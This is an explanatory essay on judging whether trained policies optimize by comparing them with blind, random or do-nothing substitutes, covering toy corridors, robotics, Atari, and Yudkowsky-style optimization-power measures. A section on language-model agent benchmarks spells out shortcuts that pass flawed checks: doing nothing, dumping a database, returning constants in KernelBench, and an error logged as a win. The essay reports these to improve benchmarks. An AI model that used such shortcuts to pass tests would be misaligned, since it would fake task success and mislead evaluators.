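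The size of such a lead depends on the task. Suppose the absorbing goal is moved to the middle of the corridor, cell 2, and the walker starts at either end with equal probability. A policy that sees its position always arrives in two steps. With a limit of two steps, a blind policy can only guess a side, and it succeeds at most half the time. With a limit of four steps, the blind sequence right, right, left, left always works. A walker from the left end reaches the goal after two steps and stays there, while a walker from the right end presses against the wall for two steps and then walks to the goal. Knowing the starting position therefore raises the best achievable success rate by 50 percentage points under the two-step limit, but does not raise it under the four-step limit.

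Finding the best blind policy is often impractical. The corridor has only 16 sequences of four moves, but two actions over sixty steps give more than 10¹⁸. Experimenters usually have to settle for the best one they can find, and the trained policy's lead over it might vanish if they searched longer.

### Two meanings of "frozen"

A "frozen policy" can be one whose weights no longer change or one whose actions no longer respond to the state. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* uses "frozen" in the first sense, for vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A frozen model of this kind no longer learns but still responds to every new image.

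A thermostat never learns, so it behaves like a policy with frozen weights, and it still keeps the room near 20 °C. Jamming its switch freezes its actions, and the room then drifts away from that temperature. A system that still reaches its target with its weights frozen didn't need further learning, and if it also does so with its actions frozen, it didn't need to react, at least under the conditions of the test.

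### A cylinder in a water channel

Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) compared several of these substitutes in a physical experiment at ETH Zürich, reported in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*. They placed a cylinder in a tabletop channel of flowing water and trained a policy to rotate it. Some training runs rewarded the policy for increasing the drag on the cylinder, and others for reducing it. The policy observed the drag, its own previous command, the motor's speed and a detailed estimate of the flow behind the cylinder. The percentages below are changes relative to the drag without control, which is the no-op baseline.

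| Controller | Increase in drag, when that was the aim | Reduction in drag, when that was the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation back and forth at a fixed rhythm | 26.6 ± 0.7 | 29.7 ± 1.3 |
| Trained policy | 25.5 ± 0.9 | 32.4 ± 1.6 |
| Replay of the trained policy's actions | 23.2 ± 2.2 | 32.1 ± 3.0 |
| Policy trained without the flow estimate | 1.8 ± 4.3 | 31.4 ± 2.1 |

The trained policy clearly beats the no-op baseline in both tasks. Compared with the fixed rhythm, a blind policy based on recipes from experiments decades earlier, it has a far smaller lead at reducing drag (2.7 points) and is 1.1 points worse at increasing it. The fixed rhythm is a good blind policy but not necessarily the best one, since each one-minute episode contained 1,800 commands, too many for anyone to try every sequence.

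The replays performed nearly as well as the live policy, which had a small advantage when the aim was to increase drag. Before each run, the experimenters let the water settle for a minute so that the starting conditions were similar, though not identical. Terpin and D'Andrea caution that similar averages under these conditions do not show that feedback plays no role. They therefore also checked whether the fluctuations in motor speed and drag within episodes differed more between live runs and replays than among the replays themselves.

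The actions worked without observation, but the learner needed observation to find some of them. None of ten training runs without the flow estimate produced a policy that increased drag substantially. Terpin and D'Andrea suggest that the timing of rewards explains this. In 94.4 per cent of the trajectories they analysed, drag fell at first after the policy began to act, even in most of those where it later rose and stayed high. A learner trained to reduce drag is rewarded for this early dip, while one trained to increase drag is at first penalised for it. Action replay removes the policy's reaction during the run, but the recorded actions still reflect what the policy learned from observing the flow in training. A successful replay is therefore not evidence that the policy could have been trained without observations.

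### A bottle cap passes the test

Some definitions of optimization use the comparison with a substitute to decide whether a system is an optimizer. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan describes their general form in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Under these definitions, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be without the system or with the system's parts randomly scrambled.

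In 2018 Filan argued against this idea with the example of a bottle cap, which he credited largely to Abram Demski, another researcher in the field. Without the cap, or with a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. With the cap on, it stays inside. The cap therefore passes the test for the goal of keeping water in the bottle, although it is only a rigid object. Whoever designed it was optimizing, and the cap was the result. (Filan's other example, the human liver, concerns where the boundary of an optimizing system lies.)

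If the substitute is the best constant action, the cap has no lead over it, because the cap does the same thing whatever happens to the water. But the corridor policy that always moves right has no lead either, and it may come from long training or from a network that plans its route and finds the same answer each time. Comparing outcomes can't distinguish these cases. Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to the algorithm's internal workings, so that one could recognise an optimizer without running it. *The ground of optimization* claims to resolve his difficult cases by looking at the whole system instead of removing a part, and the capped bottle does fail Flint's definition.

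### A Go player fails it

Filan later found a counterexample in the opposite direction. He modeled it on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's cases, which challenge the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In a typical case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. The chip never activates. Alice seems responsible even though she would have shot Bob either way.

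In Filan's version, a fairly good Go player is trying to win a game by imagining what would follow from each possible move and picking moves that improve his chances. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays very badly, dies or vanishes. Shin is the stronger player, so removing or scrambling the first player makes his side more likely to win. The test therefore doesn't count him as optimizing for a win, though he plainly is.

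No substitute for the player fixes this. A no-op player, a random player and a player working through a fixed list of moves would all play badly enough for Shin to step in. Shin is part of the player's environment, and he does the player's job better than the player did. Similarly, if a room has a second thermostat that switches on only when the first fails, disconnecting the first leaves the room just as warm, even though the first had been controlling the heat alone. An experimenter could disable Shin as well, and the player's lead would return because the substitute would lose, but this would measure the player's contribution in an environment he was not in.

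The bottle cap and the Go player suggest that two questions have become mixed up: how much the outcome depends on a part, and whether that part is optimizing. Comparison with a substitute measures only the first. The outcome depends heavily on the cap, which isn't optimizing, and hardly at all on the player, who is. So a trained policy's lead over a substitute, or lack of one, doesn't prove whether the policy selects its actions for their results.

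### Judging goals by the agent's own beliefs

A reader's comment on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* defends inferring goals from results. If the player's only goal was for his side to win, failing to hand over to Shin was a mistake, and the test correctly gives him a lower score. He may instead have been optimizing very well for something else, such as winning by himself or having fun.

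This defence could be made for any behaviour, because any behaviour is perfect for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. *Defining optimization* describes the same difficulty for outcomes, where one can always claim that whatever happened was the target. The Dovetail group doesn't consider this a serious threat to its definitions. The commenter proposes allowing only goals that have a simple description in some agreed language.

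A harder problem is that the player doesn't know Shin is there. The commenter illustrates it with a woman who has spent her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have given her every proof that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but in fact it destroys them. She presses it regularly because she likes paintings, yet an observer who looked only at the results would conclude that she wants to destroy them. The commenter would judge her by her own beliefs. Across all the situations she might be in given her evidence, such a button creates paintings more often than it destroys them.

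The Go player passes the test by the same reasoning. As far as he knows, nobody would play if he left, and his side would lose. His moves make a win more likely than it would be if that belief were true and he left.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the beliefs. An observer could use one fixed prior (a set of probabilities held before seeing the evidence) for every agent, but then any agent with a different prior would look foolish, and the observer would misread its goals. The observer could instead extract each agent's own prior, but that requires working out how the agent represents the world. The commenter calls this problem *ontology identification* and considers it the central one. For a trained network, it means finding the relevant beliefs in the weights and activations. An experimenter who only wanted to compare success rates would have to solve this much harder problem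 first.

### Choosing the default

A substitute policy is one way of specifying a default, meaning what would have happened otherwise. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), LessWrong contributor mattmacdermott describes the default as our beliefs about the outcome if we don't act, or if we take some default action, and adds in a footnote that it could even be the state of affairs before we act. These can all differ in the thermostat's room, which might be at 10 °C before anyone acts, sink to 5 °C if the heater stays off, and rise to 25 °C if the default action is to leave it on.

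A commenter on the post objects that finding the right default "is the entire problem, basically." A measure of optimization should reflect that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but it does so only if its default already makes tacos less likely in the desert. Whoever chooses the default must therefore already know how hard the task is, which is close to what the measure was supposed to show.

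In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski (2023) finds a related difficulty in Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to measure an agent's optimization against a baseline. An observer believes that a friend will drive to the airport but doesn't know which route they will take. As the baseline, the observer imagines the friend turning at random at every junction. Demski points out that this baseline doesn't come from the observer's real beliefs, in which the friend reaches the airport whichever turns they take. To construct it, the observer has to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping all other beliefs the same. Doing that in general requires already being able to tell which part of the world is the agent. Engineers who test a trained policy already know which network to remove, but they still have to choose a replacement.

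As another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, every measure of optimization depends on some assumption about what would have happened otherwise, even when that assumption is unstated. The commenter imagines listing every possible outcome, including countless ways for the laws of physics to break, and counting them all as equally likely. Any object would then seem to be a superb optimizer for keeping the laws of physics intact.

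Another commenter proposes replacing imagined alternatives with a controlled experiment. To measure what a tidying robot does, an experimenter records what happens in a messy room with the robot in it, then recreates the same mess and records what happens without it. The result then depends on two recorded runs rather than on anyone's beliefs. This works well for a policy in a simulator, where an engineer can restore the same starting state as often as needed. But "without it" can mean a room with no robot, a room with the robot switched off in the middle of the floor, or a room where the robot's network has random weights and it drives into the furniture. The trained robot's lead will probably be largest over the robot with random weights, which may leave the room messier than it was.

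## What have simple baselines revealed about benchmark tasks?

Researchers have tested blind, random or untrained policies on many benchmarks, the standard collections of tasks used to compare learning methods. Some of these policies fail completely, while others match trained ones. A high score from one of them means that the task requires less than it seems to, but it does not show how a trained policy achieved its score on the same task.

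### Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets programs play games written for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) compares learning agents with three policies that do not learn. The first acts at random, and the second always takes the best single action for each game. The third repeats one action, again the best for each game, 95 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The experimenters drew 50 test games at random. Each learning agent trained for 5,000 episodes, then played 500 more with learning switched off.

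The game Freeway shows why a random policy is not enough as the only baseline. The player guides a chicken across a busy road, and a car that hits the chicken only knocks it back. Holding the joystick up therefore scores points steadily, while a random player goes up and down equally often and hardly ever gets across.

Later work usually reports Atari results on a scale that runs from the random player to a human one:

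normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) used this formula in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, which introduced a network that learns to play from the screen image. Scores in Pong, a table tennis game, run from −21 to 21. Random play averaged −20.7, a professional games tester 9.3 and the network 18.9. The network's normalised score is therefore (18.9 + 20.7) / (9.3 + 20.7) = 39.6 / 30, or 132 per cent.

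Subtracting the random score removes the points a player would get by pressing buttons at random, but a player can score higher than that without looking at the screen. On Freeway, for example, a policy that always presses up would have a clearly positive normalised score.

Even a score of 132 per cent in Pong does not prove that the network had to see the ball. The original emulator had no randomness, so a recorded sequence of moves that won once would win again from the same start. Mnih and colleagues varied the start by leaving the controls idle for a random number of frames, up to 30. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) described how far evaluation methods had diverged. It also added "sticky actions", which make the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the new one, so a memorised sequence soon gets out of step with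 the game.

### Guessing the weights

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, measured the difficulty of several classic control tasks without training anything. For each task, they drew the weights of 10,000 small networks at random, let each network play 20 episodes and looked at the spread of scores. They found that some of the untrained networks performed well, and concluded that a few popular benchmarks are trivial.

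One of the tasks is CartPole, in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on top of it. The observation consists of four numbers: the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, all positive to the right. The simplest network pushes right whenever

w₁x + w₂v + w₃θ + w₄ω > 0

and left otherwise. To catch a falling pole, the cart has to move in the direction of the fall, so w₃ and w₄ should both be positive. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, one network in four meets this condition. Not all of those succeed, since the cart can also run off its track, but a search through random networks has a good chance of finding one that does.

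In CartPole, a policy that pushes at random soon drops the pole. The successful untrained networks keep it up by reacting to its movements, so they still depend on feedback. Their success shows that useful feedback rules are common among small networks, which leaves little for training to find. A trained policy on this task may therefore do all the balancing but owe very little of its ability to the learning algorithm.

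### Rewards for staying alive

CartPole gives one point per step, whatever the policy does, until the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or time runs out. The per-step reward therefore doesn't describe balancing. The policy can still learn to balance because the episode ends when the pole falls, so keeping it up longer earns more points.

Suppose an agent receives a constant reward c at each step and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. If its episode lasts T steps, its total discounted reward is

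c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With a constant reward of c = 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that falls after 50 steps collects a discounted total of 39.5, while one that stays up for 500 collects 99.3. If c is negative, the agent does best by ending the episode as soon as it can.

An episode ends in an absorbing state, which learning software normally values at zero, so a constant positive reward c favours policies that survive longer. If the agent kept receiving c in that state forever, every policy would collect c/(1 − γ), and the reward would favour none of them.

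Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this bias in imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a programmed reward. In the methods examined in their paper, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, a second network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns more reward when the network finds the two harder to tell apart. One common formula for this reward is positive for every action, however unlike the expert's. On a task that ends when the robot falls, the agent is then rewarded for staying up even if the second network has learned nothing about the expert. On a task that ends with success, the same formula gives the agent a reason to delay finishing. Another common formula is always negative and creates the opposite incentives. The paper's remedy is to include the absorbing state in the learning, so that its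 reward also comes from the comparison with the expert.

An imitator that stays upright may therefore have learned nothing from its demonstrations. Its policy may still be what keeps it balanced, because the rule about falling supplied only the goal, and the policy had to find the movements.

Explicit survival bonuses can have a similar effect. For the simulated robots Hopper, Walker and Ant, the standard reward includes one point for each step the robot stays within set limits, such as a minimum height, and the episode ends when it leaves them. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) removed the bonus during training because it drew their search towards policies that stand still for a thousand steps.

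### Walking without sensing the body

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, replaced the neural network on these robots and two others with a set of sine curves. The target angle of joint i at time t is

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

The constants aᵢ and bᵢ set the size and centre of the swing, and φᵢ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. The formula doesn't depend on the robot's state, so one could compute every target before the run begins. A search algorithm adjusted the constants, about a dozen in all, using only the total score of each episode.

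The table shows average scores over ten repetitions. SAC and DDPG are reinforcement learning algorithms that train neural networks, here for a million steps. The last column gives the oscillators' scores when the search had three times the usual budget.

| Task | SAC | DDPG | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (a jointed chain in fluid) | 240 | 25 | 356 | 357 |
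| Hopper (one leg) | 4,039 | 1,240 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Walker (two legs) | 3,192 | 563 | 1,508 | 2,500 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4,514 | 265 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 10,538 | 11,267 | 2,400 | 4,003 |

On Swimmer, the oscillators beat every trained network. Raffin and colleagues published an example program that moves the two joints at 0.62 cycles per second, with one joint a twentieth of a cycle behind the other. When they moved both joints in step, the score fell to −119 because the swimmer drifted backwards. A policy for this task therefore needs the right rhythm but no observation of the swimmer's position.

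The scores on Hopper and Walker surprised Raffin and colleagues more, since one might expect a legged robot to need feedback to balance. The oscillators reached 31 per cent of SAC's score on Hopper and 47 per cent on Walker, and 51 and 78 per cent with the tripled search budget. This large improvement suggests that the best blind policy would score higher still, so SAC's remaining lead doesn't measure how much its networks gain from sensing.

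The survival bonus complicates the comparison. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stays within the limits throughout collects 1,000 points before covering any ground. Most of the oscillators' 1,241 points on Hopper may be payment for not falling, though avoiding a fall on one leg without sensing it is already an achievement. On Ant, networks trained with PPO, another widely used algorithm, averaged 796, less than an ant would earn by standing unharmed for the whole episode. (Raffin and colleagues judge the oscillators comparable to PPO overall, but they list identical PPO results for Hopper and Walker, and at least one of these is probably a copying error.)

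The oscillators also relied on feedback from a controller at each joint, which compares the target angle with the actual one and computes a torque to close the gap. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment because real robots usually come with one, so the policy itself receives no sensor readings even though the closed loop uses them. The standard tasks take torques as actions, so a trained network has to learn to do what the joint controllers do for the oscillators. The choice of sine curves also reflects what people already know about walking.

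### Noise, broken sensors and pushes

Raffin and colleagues then disturbed their trained policies by adding random noise to one sensor, setting its reading to zero, or fixing it at five, a large value. SAC's performance fell rapidly under noise or sensor failure. PPO and a method that trains linear policies were the most robust of the learned policies, but they also got worse. The oscillators never read the sensor, so their scores did not change.

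SAC trained with noise on the same sensor largely kept its performance, so a good policy can do without that reading, even though the original SAC networks depended on it. A drop in performance after a sensor fails is therefore evidence that the policy uses the sensor, but it doesn't show whether the task requires it.

In the last test, Raffin and colleagues pushed the robots with a force of 5 newtons in random directions, about 50 times per episode. This did worsen the performance of the oscillators, which cannot detect a push or recover from a fall. The researchers conclude that open-loop control is not a complete solution for walking.

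SAC and the oscillators were also compared on a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with springs between its motors and legs. Both learned in simulation, with a reward for distance covered in five seconds, and then ran ten times on the real robot.

| Policy | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC's policy had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulator but hardly moved the real robot. The oscillators produce smooth movements by design, and 0.36 metres per second was the fastest walk on record for this robot. The test was harsh on SAC because Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual aids to transfer, such as randomising the simulator during training. SAC also observed only the positions and velocities of the joints, with no direct measurement of whether the body was tilting,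 so this was not a test of balance.

The springs and the ground help produce the quadruped's gait, as the slope and the impacts did for McGeer's passive walker. Unlike the walker, the quadruped also needs motors, and the search had to find a rhythm that suits its body.

### Replaying a trained gait

*Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its open-loop movements from trained networks instead of sine curves. The networks learned to make a simulated quadruped trot and bound. They received 64 measurements of nine kinds, such as joint angles and the direction of gravity, and output target angles for twelve joints. The researchers recorded these targets over two gait cycles and repeated them without reading the sensors. They compared the replays with the live policies on flat ground and on random bumps up to 3 centimetres high,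 and concluded that the robot needs feedback to correct its movements.

Yu and colleagues trained a second group of networks on only the kinds of measurement that most influenced the first group's actions, and started each training episode from a hand-picked pose that suited the gait. Replays from this second group were typically steadier than those from the first. They attribute the difference to the starting poses, which led the learner towards more conservative movements. How well a replay works therefore depends on which gait the policy happened to learn, as well as on the robot and the ground.

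Even the live policies rely partly on a fixed rhythm. Each network received measurements and a clock signal that gave the current point in the gait cycle. Yu and colleagues estimated how strongly each input affects the output. They attribute 28 per cent of the influence on trotting and 38 per cent on bounding to the clock signal, more than to any one kind of measurement. Without the clock, the robot failed to learn a cyclic motion.

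Networks trained on the five least influential kinds of measurement reached only 11.7 per cent of the full networks' forward speed when trotting and 5.9 per cent when bounding. They still had the clock, so in principle they could have output any repeating sequence of joint targets, including those that Yu and colleagues replayed. Training may therefore have failed to find a blind gait even though one exists. In Terpin and D'Andrea's cylinder experiments, too, a policy needed more information to learn than to act.

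Yu and colleagues' scoring method also gives a fairly high score to a robot that fails to move. It averages five measures: speed, heading, body height, body orientation and economy of torque. A robot that stood still at the right height would score zero for speed but full marks for height and orientation, and nearly full marks for torque. These last three measures hardly distinguish a motionless robot from a trotting one, so a low speed score is much better evidence of failure than a modest drop in the average.

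### Language-model agents that do nothing

Many recent benchmarks test language models that use software tools, and a trivial agent can score similarly well on them. The do-nothing agent mentioned earlier passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* traces the result to requests that the agent should refuse. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket in a database, find that it is non-refundable and decline. The benchmark checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that never replies also passes. Tasks of this kind make up 38 per cent of the airline set and 6 per cent of the retail set. An agent that outputs the entire database scores slightly higher, at 40 and 9.6 per cent, because a few other tasks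 check only whether the reply contains certain text.

Repeating the test doesn't expose the problem. To measure reliability, τ-bench also reports how often an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. The do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, so it scores 38 per cent for any k.

If the do-nothing agent replaces the random player in the Atari formula, and a perfect score replaces the human's, the GPT-4o agent scores (35 − 38) / (100 − 38), or about −5 per cent. The agent may still have some skill. Out of 100 tasks, it might correctly refuse 20 of the 38 impossible requests and complete 15 of the 62 possible ones, for a score of 35. The do-nothing agent could never complete those 15. Separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would show this difference, which the single score does not.

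The same paper found related faults in other benchmarks. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, includes questions with no answer, and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the benchmark tests these programs on random inputs. Programs that ignore their input, the equivalent of a constant action, could pass two of the tasks. One task is to compute mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to one, so their mean is always 1/n, and a program that returns 1/n would pass. The other is to compute relu(x − 2), which is zero whenever x is below 2, so a program that always returns zero would pass if the test inputs all lie between 0 and 1.

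To guard against such faults, the paper recommends that benchmark designers publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. According to its checklist, neither KernelBench nor OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, had done so. A low score rules out only the shortcuts that the trivial agent takes. For example, an agent that does nothing would score zero even if the test's answers were in a readable file on the same computer.

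### Screening games for lucky wins

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, was tested for lucky wins before its release. Each game has several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how its designers screened levels against random play. A program first played at random for up to 50,000 steps to confirm that no level could be won by accident, and a longer run of a million steps tested every level after the first. The designers also mapped each level's states as a network, with an arrow for every action, and used it to calculate or bound a random player's chance of winning. They accepted a level if this chance was at most 1 in 10,000.

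The first level of each game is a tutorial, where the designers tolerate occasional lucky wins. In one game, a random player wins this level with probability 1/355. That rate is somewhat hard to reconcile with the 50,000-step test. If each attempt took 100 steps, the test would include 500 attempts, and the chance of at least one win would be 1 − (354/355)⁵⁰⁰, or about 76 per cent. The designers may have exempted tutorials from the shorter test too, though their description applies it to every level.

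The scoring further reduces the value of luck. An agent's score for a level is the square of the ratio of the human's number of actions to its own, so an agent that needs five times as many actions as the human gets 4 per cent. In a game with five levels, the tutorial counts for one fifteenth of the total, so a lucky win there at that pace would add less than 0.3 percentage points to the game's score.

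*Explore Before You Solve* (2026) disputes how well the 25 public games resist simple strategies. It reports that ten of them can be won with a single blind action and eight by repeating one action enough times. The other seven need a click or a repeated action at suitable coordinates. These findings are hard to reconcile with the screening, because a random player should find a one-action win by chance long before 50,000 steps. The paper also reports that in a local version of the game software, a click without coordinates causes an error, which the software records as a win. Some of the one-action wins may come from this fault, and the figures need independent confirmation. The paper limits its criticism to the public games.

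ARC-AGI-3's designers do not treat scores on the public games as evidence of progress. They released a program that scores 100 per cent on all of them by replaying recorded human games. A random player's failure at a game therefore doesn't show that the player must look at the screen, because a fixed sequence of actions can win once someone has found it. The official evaluation uses 110 private games, for which contestants have no recordings.

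## How many bits of optimization does the policy add?

A trained policy's success rate can exceed a random policy's by at most 100 percentage points. If the trained policy always reaches its goal, its lead is 99 points when the random policy succeeds once in a hundred runs, and almost exactly 100 when the random policy succeeds once in a billion. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their success rates is 6.6 bits for the first task and 29.9 bits for the second.

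In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a scale of this kind. It requires a ranking of all possible outcomes from worst to best, according to the preferences of the process under study. If x is the outcome that occurred, its optimization power is

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes)

For the second best of eight outcomes, the fraction is 2/8 and the optimization power is 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the fraction.

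Yudkowsky also describes the number as the improbability of the outcome "in the absence of optimization". Counting captures this only if all outcomes would otherwise be equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the process doesn't act:

OP(x) = −log₂ P_default(an outcome at least as good as x)

If a policy's results vary from run to run, its optimization power is the average over those results.

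The ball in the valley shows why the default matters. If we divide the valley into 1,024 equal stretches and the ball comes to rest in the lowest one, counting outcomes gives 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits. But the ball ends there without any policy, so the default probability is 1 and a policy attached to the ball adds 0 bits. The 10 bits measure how small the target is, and here gravity and friction account for all of them.

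### The corridor in bits

In the five-cell corridor, we use the random policy as the default and count any arrival within the time limit as a success. With a limit of 4 steps, the random policy arrives with probability 1/16, so the trained policy, which always moves right, adds 4 bits. With 8 steps, the probability is 1/4 and the trained policy adds 2 bits. Without a limit, the random policy is certain to arrive, so the trained policy adds 0 bits, although it makes the same four moves in all three cases.

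When the step limit equals the distance to the goal, each required move adds one bit, so a goal 100 cells away with a limit of 100 steps is worth 100 bits. Without a limit, the goal is worth 0 bits at any distance.

The result also depends on how we rank the outcomes. If earlier arrivals rank higher, arriving at step 4 counts as 4 bits with any limit of at least 4 steps, or with no limit, because the random policy has a 1/16 chance of doing at least as well. If we instead rank outcomes by the walker's position after four steps, partial progress also counts. Ending in cell 3 counts as 3 bits, because two of the sixteen random sequences get that far or further.

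A different default changes the number again. With the 4-step limit, "always right" adds 6.3 bits over a random policy that can also wait, 0.6 bits over the frozen checkpoint that moves right nine times in ten, 0 bits over the best constant action, and infinitely many over the no-op policy, which never arrives. A deterministic default in a deterministic environment can only give zero or infinity, because each outcome has probability 1 or 0. If the conditions vary, the number can fall in between. Suppose the weather never gets warmer than 20 °C, and one day in 32 is mild enough to keep the thermostat's room in the target band with the heater off. A thermostat that succeeds every day then adds 5 bits over leaving the heater off.

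In most systems nobody can calculate the default probability, so experimenters have to estimate it by running the default (random) policy. This is easy for 4 bits, where that policy succeeds about once in 16 runs, but at 40 bits it would succeed about once in a trillion. If a million random runs produce no success, the experimenter can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true probability is below about three in a million, which makes a success by the tested policy worth at least 18 bits. ARC-AGI-3's limit on lucky wins, 1 in 10,000, corresponds to 13.3 bits per level. Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to calculate exact values for most real problems, and regards the measure as an ideal standard.

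### Effort and evidence

Early readers disputed whether the measure should be called *power*. One objected that it ignores the number of trials. Another compared an optimizer that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many. If both landscapes are the same size, and each has the same number of points at least as high as the one its optimizer reaches, both optimizers get the same number of bits, although finding the highest of many peaks seems harder. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, and that difficulty depends on the search method.

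In the forum discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, a participant defends the measure by arguing that it implicitly includes the use of resources such as computing time and memory. This is true only if using those resources affects how good the outcome is. In the corridor, wasted steps lower the score only if outcomes are ranked by arrival time or if the extra steps make the walker miss the limit.

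Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, measure cost directly. They define search efficiency as the base-10 logarithm of the cost of a random walk divided by the cost of the organism's search. They estimate that amoebae following a chemical trail, and flatworms regenerating their heads in water containing barium, search between 200 and 10²¹ times as efficiently as a random walk, or about 2.3 to 21 on this scale. In the corridor, the random policy needs 20 steps on average and "always right" needs 4, so if every step costs the same, the search efficiency of "always right" is log₁₀ 5, or 0.7. This measure needs no time limit, and a policy scores higher for reaching the goal sooner, even if the environment would eventually have produced the same result. The score grows much more slowly with distance than optimization power does. At a distance of 100 cells, the random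 policy needs 101 times as many steps as "always right", which gives a score of 2.0, while optimization power under the tightest time limit is 100 bits.

A highly optimized outcome is evidence for an optimizer only if it is more probable with one than without one. Yudkowsky argues that such an outcome is strong evidence because it would be surprising without an optimizer, but a commenter correctly objects that this repeats a well-known error about p-values. If every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though chance alone would do at least that well only once in 1,024 times. Optimization power measures only how improbable such a good outcome is by default, so using it as evidence also requires knowing what an optimizer would probably have done.

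Yudkowsky also considers a coin that always lands heads. If heads is the preferred side and the default is a fair coin, thirty heads in a row count as 30 bits of optimization. But "the coin always comes up heads" predicts just as much without attributing a preference to the coin. He therefore accepts talk of goals only where it shortens the description of what happens, even after counting the length of the description of the goals. This condition also excludes the bottle cap, whose behaviour is easy to predict without supposing that it wants the water to stay inside.

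### Why utilities are hard to bring in

A ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another. If the second best of three outcomes is nearly as good as the best, achieving it should arguably count as more optimization than if it were barely better than the worst, but Yudkowsky's measure gives the same number in both cases. A utility function captures the difference because it assigns a number to each outcome.

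Utilities have no natural zero or unit, which makes it difficult to measure optimization with them. A utility function describes how an agent chooses between gambles, and those choices stay the same if we add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by a positive number, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. A measure of optimization should therefore stay the same under these changes too.

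*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to do this by measuring each utility relative to that of the worst outcome. It then takes the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as x, and converts this share into bits. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 1 and 10. The best accounts for 10/11 of the default expected utility, so achieving it scores 0.14 bits. If the middle outcome has utility 9 instead of 1, the best accounts for only 10/19 and scores 0.93 bits. The formula fails on the example that motivated it, since the best outcome scores lower when it stands out more, and the middle outcome scores 0 bits in both cases because the worst contributes nothing to the total.

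The post itself rejects the formula because it depends too strongly on the worst outcome. If one adds an imaginary outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero to the example with utilities 0, 1 and 10, the score for the best outcome rises from 0.14 to 1.58 bits. (The post claims that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. By its own formula, the score approaches Yudkowsky's value instead, but an outcome that never occurs still shouldn't affect it.)

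Another approach, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, converts the utility function into a probability distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average length, in bits, of a code designed for that distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accepts the equivalence but points out that the difference in bits between two actions is their difference in expected utility. Doubling all the utilities doubles this difference without changing the agent's preferences.

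### Six requirements and an impossibility result

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who worked on these proposals together, went on in 2023 to list what a measure based on utilities should satisfy. Let p be the default distribution over outcomes, q the distribution that results from the action, and u the utility function. They wanted a score with these properties:

- Small changes in p, q or u change the score only slightly.
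- Multiplying u by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding a constant to u leaves it unchanged.
- The score is zero if q has the same expected utility as p.
- An action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
- If an action leads to one distribution with probability λ and to another otherwise, its score is the corresponding average of the two separate scores.

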